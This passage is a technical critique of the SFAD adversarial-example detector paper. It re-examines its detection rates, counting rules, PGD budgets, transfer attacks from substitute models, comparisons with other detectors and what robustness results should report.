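The paper does not state the counting rule for its comparison table. The table probably counts only successful attacks, since these three results are all within 0.3 points of the figures for successful attacks.

The method of counting matters most when an attack often fails. FGSM at ε = 0.05 hardly affected the MNIST classifier, which still labelled 96.31% of the attacked images correctly. SFAD rejected only 22.97% of the attacked images, but its total was 99.96% because that figure also counts images the classifier labelled correctly. Both figures are correct, but the total would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how often SFAD raises an alarm during an attack.

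The paper's introduction reports an "accuracy" of at least 89.8% for SFAD against every white-box attack except PGD. The 89.8% is the total for DeepFool on CIFAR-10. But on the same dataset, the total for FGSM was 79.01% at ε = 0.05 and 85.12% at ε = 0.075. The claim holds for FGSM only when the totals are averaged over five budgets. That average is 90.67% because SFAD did much better at the larger budgets.

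### PGD at larger and smaller budgets

SFAD's average total against PGD on CIFAR-10 was 65.2%, but the comparison table gives 41.20%. The counting rule can't explain this gap. PGD fooled the classifier on more than 99.5% of images at every budget, so the total and the rate for successful attacks are almost the same:

| ε | Total | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 57.91% | 57.74% |
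| 0.075 | 63.72% | 63.62% |
| 0.1 | 66.74% | 66.66% |
| 0.2 | 68.83% | 68.71% |
| 0.4 | 68.78% | 68.74% |

A stricter threshold can't explain it either, since SFAD's measured FPR in the comparison was 10.90%, slightly above the intended 10%. The remaining difference is the budget, as the 65.2% is the average of the five totals above, while the comparison used ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.06. Aldahdooh and colleagues list both sets of budgets but do not discuss how much the results differ.

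The comparison table gives only the average rate for its two budgets, but the other results make it possible to estimate each rate. If the rate at 0.06 lies between those at 0.05 and 0.075, it is between 57.7% and 63.6%. The two rates add up to 82.4%, so the rate at 0.03 must then be between about 19% and 25%. This estimate assumes that the researchers ran PGD the same way for both tables.

The lowest of these rates was measured at a budget of 0.03, which is close to the usual 8/255, so it is the most relevant to other work on CIFAR-10. Readers can't infer it from the 65.2% or 41.20% figures.

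Smaller budgets did not make every attack harder to detect. For FGSM, the same calculation gives a detection rate of 77% to 85% at ε = 0.03, compared with 75.57% at ε = 0.05.

### How SFAD ranked against other detectors

The comparison table covers seven detectors. Two are new here: NIC models the normal activity of each layer and of the connections between layers, and DNR uses support vector machines on the classifier's last three layers. The high-confidence attack is a variant of CW that makes the classifier prefer the wrong class by a large margin. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

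| Detector | FPR | FGSM | PGD | CW | High-confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFAD | 10.90% | 80.14% | 41.20% | 87.68% | 45.85% |
| NIC | 10.08% | 63.15% | 100% | 61.68% | 73.29% |
| DNR | 10.01% | 30.23% | 18.23% | 44.15% | 29.85% |
| LID | 7.30% | 76.15% | 96.81% | 64.52% | 55.03% |
| Feature Squeezing | 5.07% | 32.50% | 4.20% | 56.18% | 56.31% |
| KD-BU | 3.57% | 34.13% | 96.08% | 21.12% | 33.49% |
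| MagNet | 0.77% | 34.61% | 0.62% | 13.23% | 0.53% |

SFAD ranks first against FGSM and CW but fourth against PGD and the high-confidence attack. It also has the highest FPR, about 14 times MagNet's. Some of the other detectors would catch more attacks if they were set to reject as many clean images as SFAD does, but the table doesn't show how many more.

LID and KD-BU had a different advantage, because the researchers trained them separately on each attack in the test. The fairest comparison is between SFAD and DNR, because both train only on clean images, use the same layers and have similar FPRs. SFAD did better in all four columns.

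### When less knowledge produced a stronger attack

The researchers also tested grey-box attacks, which they made against substitute models instead of the protected classifier. The two CIFAR-10 substitutes had fewer layers than the protected classifier but were nearly as accurate on clean images (86.93% and 88.38%, compared with 89.11%).

An attacker with less information would normally be expected to do worse. With PGD on CIFAR-10 the opposite happened, while on MNIST the usual pattern held:

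| Dataset and budget | Network attacked | Rejected | Accepted and correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 | Protected classifier | 66.67% | 0.07% | 66.74% |
| | First substitute | 12.60% | 5.07% | 17.67% |
| | Second substitute | 9.60% | 4.30% | 13.90% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | Protected classifier | 68.09% | 0% | 68.09% |
| | First substitute | 54.90% | 44.44% | 99.34% |
| | Second substitute | 73.26% | 23.85% | 97.11% |
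| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | Protected classifier | 58.93% | 0% | 58.93% |
| | First substitute | 91.10% | 0.93% | 92.03% |
| | Second substitute | 82.78% | 0.20% | 82.98% |

On CIFAR-10, SFAD rejected 12.60% and 9.60% of the transferred examples, about the same share as it rejects of clean images, so at this budget it was barely better than rejecting images at random. The selection heads flagged only about 2% of the transferred examples, compared with 30.52% of those made directly on the protected classifier.

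Part of the improvement on MNIST came from failed attacks. At ε = 0.2, SFAD rejected fewer examples from the first substitute than from the protected classifier, but the classifier labelled 44.44% of them correctly. At ε = 0.4, almost no accepted image had the correct label, so the improvement there came from SFAD detecting transferred examples better.

Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest that transferred PGD examples have different features from direct ones on CIFAR-10, which makes them harder to catch. They do not say what the difference is. One possible explanation depends on how far the attack moves the protected classifier's activations:

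- After a short move, the activations lie between two classes, so SFAD's models are unsure and reject the image.
- After a longer move, they resemble those of a typical image of the wrong class, and the image passes.
- After a still longer move, they are more extreme than those of any clean image, and SFAD's models become unsure again.

A transferred attack probably moves the activations less than a direct one, because it follows another network's gradient. This smaller shift could land inside the typical range on CIFAR-10 if a direct attack overshoots it, and could fall short of the range on MNIST if a direct attack ends inside it.

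The rates at different budgets fit this account. In the next table, the figures for direct attacks include only attacks that fooled the classifier, while those for transferred attacks are shares of all attacked images.

| ε | MNIST, direct | CIFAR-10, direct | CIFAR-10, first substitute | CIFAR-10, second substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98.74% | 57.74% | 20.70% | 18.56% |
| 0.075 | 97.35% | 63.62% | 13.18% | 10.36% |
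| 0.1 | 96.31% | 66.66% | 12.60% | 9.60% |
| 0.2 | 68.09% | 68.71% | 19.64% | 19.35% |
| 0.4 | 58.93% | 68.74% | 31.76% | 54.21% |

As the budget grows, detection of direct attacks falls on MNIST and rises on CIFAR-10, which would be expected if the attacks are moving into the typical range on MNIST and out of it on CIFAR-10. Detection of transferred CIFAR-10 attacks first falls and then rises. The same account would also explain the low detection rate for direct PGD at ε = 0.03, but it remains a guess because the paper includes no measurements of the activations. A simple test would be to compare the activations' distances from the class averages for direct and transferred examples.

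The contrast on CIFAR-10 looks especially large at ε = 0.1 because both substitutes produced their lowest totals at that budget. Averaged over the five budgets, their totals were 24.6% and 26.3%, still far below the 65.2% for direct attacks.

PGD was also the exception among the attacks. For CW on CIFAR-10, the total rose from 90.02% for direct examples to 98.64% and 97.24% for transferred ones. SFAD rejected fewer of the transferred images, but many more of them failed to fool the classifier.

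The paper claims that SFAD outperforms other detectors against attacks from substitute models, but its comparison table contains no such attacks and so offers no evidence for this claim. The low PGD totals also limit SFAD's robustness against better-informed attackers. Someone who has the protected classifier can still train a substitute and attack that instead, so SFAD's worst-case total at ε = 0.1 is at most 13.9%, not 66.74%.

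### Four figures for the high-confidence attack

The March version gives a total of 56.02% for the high-confidence attack on CIFAR-10, and 40.32% when only successful attacks count. If both figures describe the same examples, the earlier formula gives the share of images on which the attack fooled the classifier:

(1 − 0.5602) / (1 − 0.4032) = 0.74.

The classifier would then have been right on the other 26%. The total includes these as successes for SFAD but the lower figure does not, which accounts for the whole gap of almost 16 points.

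The comparison table gives 45.85%. If the table counts only successful attacks, as it seems to for CW and DeepFool, this figure should be close to 40.32%, but it is 5.5 points higher. The differences for the other three attacks were at most 0.3 points, so a slightly different threshold is unlikely to explain the gap, although it could affect one attack more than another.

The MNIST results contain a similar mismatch. Aldahdooh and colleagues call SFAD "fully" robust against the high-confidence attack on MNIST, with a score of 100%, but the comparison table gives 99.36%. If SFAD missed nothing, its rate for successful attacks would also have to be 100%. The researchers may have generated new examples for the comparison, perhaps with different attack settings, but they do not say so.

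The June version changed the CIFAR-10 total to 57.76% without explanation, and the journal version repeats this figure. If the classifier was still right on 26% of the attacked images, 57.76% implies that SFAD caught about 43% of successful attacks, which closes less than half of the gap to 45.85%. An accuracy of 22% would close the gap, but the June version does not report the classifier's accuracy under this attack.

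It also omits the size of the margin the attack required. The researchers say that if an attacker raises the confidence level, a designer can adjust SFAD by choosing different layers. That would help only once the designer knew about the stronger attack.

### What 100% would imply

SFAD's best CIFAR-10 result is a total of 100% against FGSM at ε = 0.4. This can't be a worst-case figure, because by Tramèr's theorem, robust detection at a distance ε implies robust classification at ε/2.

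The classifier mislabels 10.89% of clean images, and SFAD's measured FPR was 10.90%. If no attack got through, robust accuracy with detection would be at least

1 − (0.1089 + 0.1090 + 0) = 78.2%.

If this held for every attack at ε = 0.4, a classifier with at least 78.2% robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 (51/255) would have to exist. The most robust of the ten RobustBench classifiers that Talluri listed in 2026 reaches 71.07% at 8/255. The implied classifier would have higher robust accuracy, even though the changes to its inputs could be more than six times as large.

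The paper's other results show, without a theorem, that the figure is not a worst case. PGD at the same budget lowered the total to 68.78%. A budget of 0.4 also allows every attack at 0.1, including the transferred PGD examples that gave a total of 13.9%.

FGSM at ε = 0.4 is easy to detect because it makes images very noisy, changing every pixel value by 0.4 unless the value reaches the end of the scale first. The classifier was right on 9.75% of these images, about the same as guessing among ten classes, and SFAD's confidence check alone rejected 99.99%. The selection heads flagged only 9.83%, down from 71.34% at ε = 0.2, so selection uncertainty contributed almost nothing to the 100%.

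Aldahdooh and colleagues acknowledge that SFAD's performance will drop if an attacker can design changes that fool both the classifier and the detector at once, and they do not present the 100% as a guarantee against all attacks.

### What to report with a robustness figure

Publishing the raw counts would settle many of these questions. The benchmark site *detectors review*, whose code the researchers used for their comparison, displays only the detection rate and FPR, but it also provides files with the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. Readers can use these counts to recalculate a rate or check which inputs it covers.

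The next table lists what a paper needs to state, besides counts, to make a result reproducible. It uses the June 2021 version of SFAD's paper as an example.

| Item | What to state | In SFAD's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Architecture, training data and clean accuracy of the protected classifier, support models and any substitutes | Gives the clean accuracy of the classifier and substitutes, but not of the support models |
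| Settings | Every value chosen before or after training, and the data used to choose it | Gives the coverage, penalty and selection thresholds, but not the confidence thresholds or how the researchers chose the settings |
| Threshold and FPR | The clean images used to set the threshold, and the intended and measured FPR of the whole detector | Gives an intended FPR of 10% and a measured one of 10.90% on CIFAR-10, but does not identify the images |
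| Attacker knowledge | What the attacker knows about the classifier and, separately, about the detector | States both: knowledge of the classifier varies, and the attacker knows nothing about the detector |
| Attacks and budgets | Norm, ε, steps, restarts, software version and the network attacked, with a separate result for each budget | Gives ε for FGSM and PGD, but leaves PGD's steps to the software's defaults and averages the two budgets in the comparison |
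| Counting rule | Which inputs the rate covers, and whether a correct classification counts as a success | States the rule for the main tables, but not for the comparison |
| Seeds | The number of training runs, their seeds and the spread of results | Gives single values without seeds or a spread |
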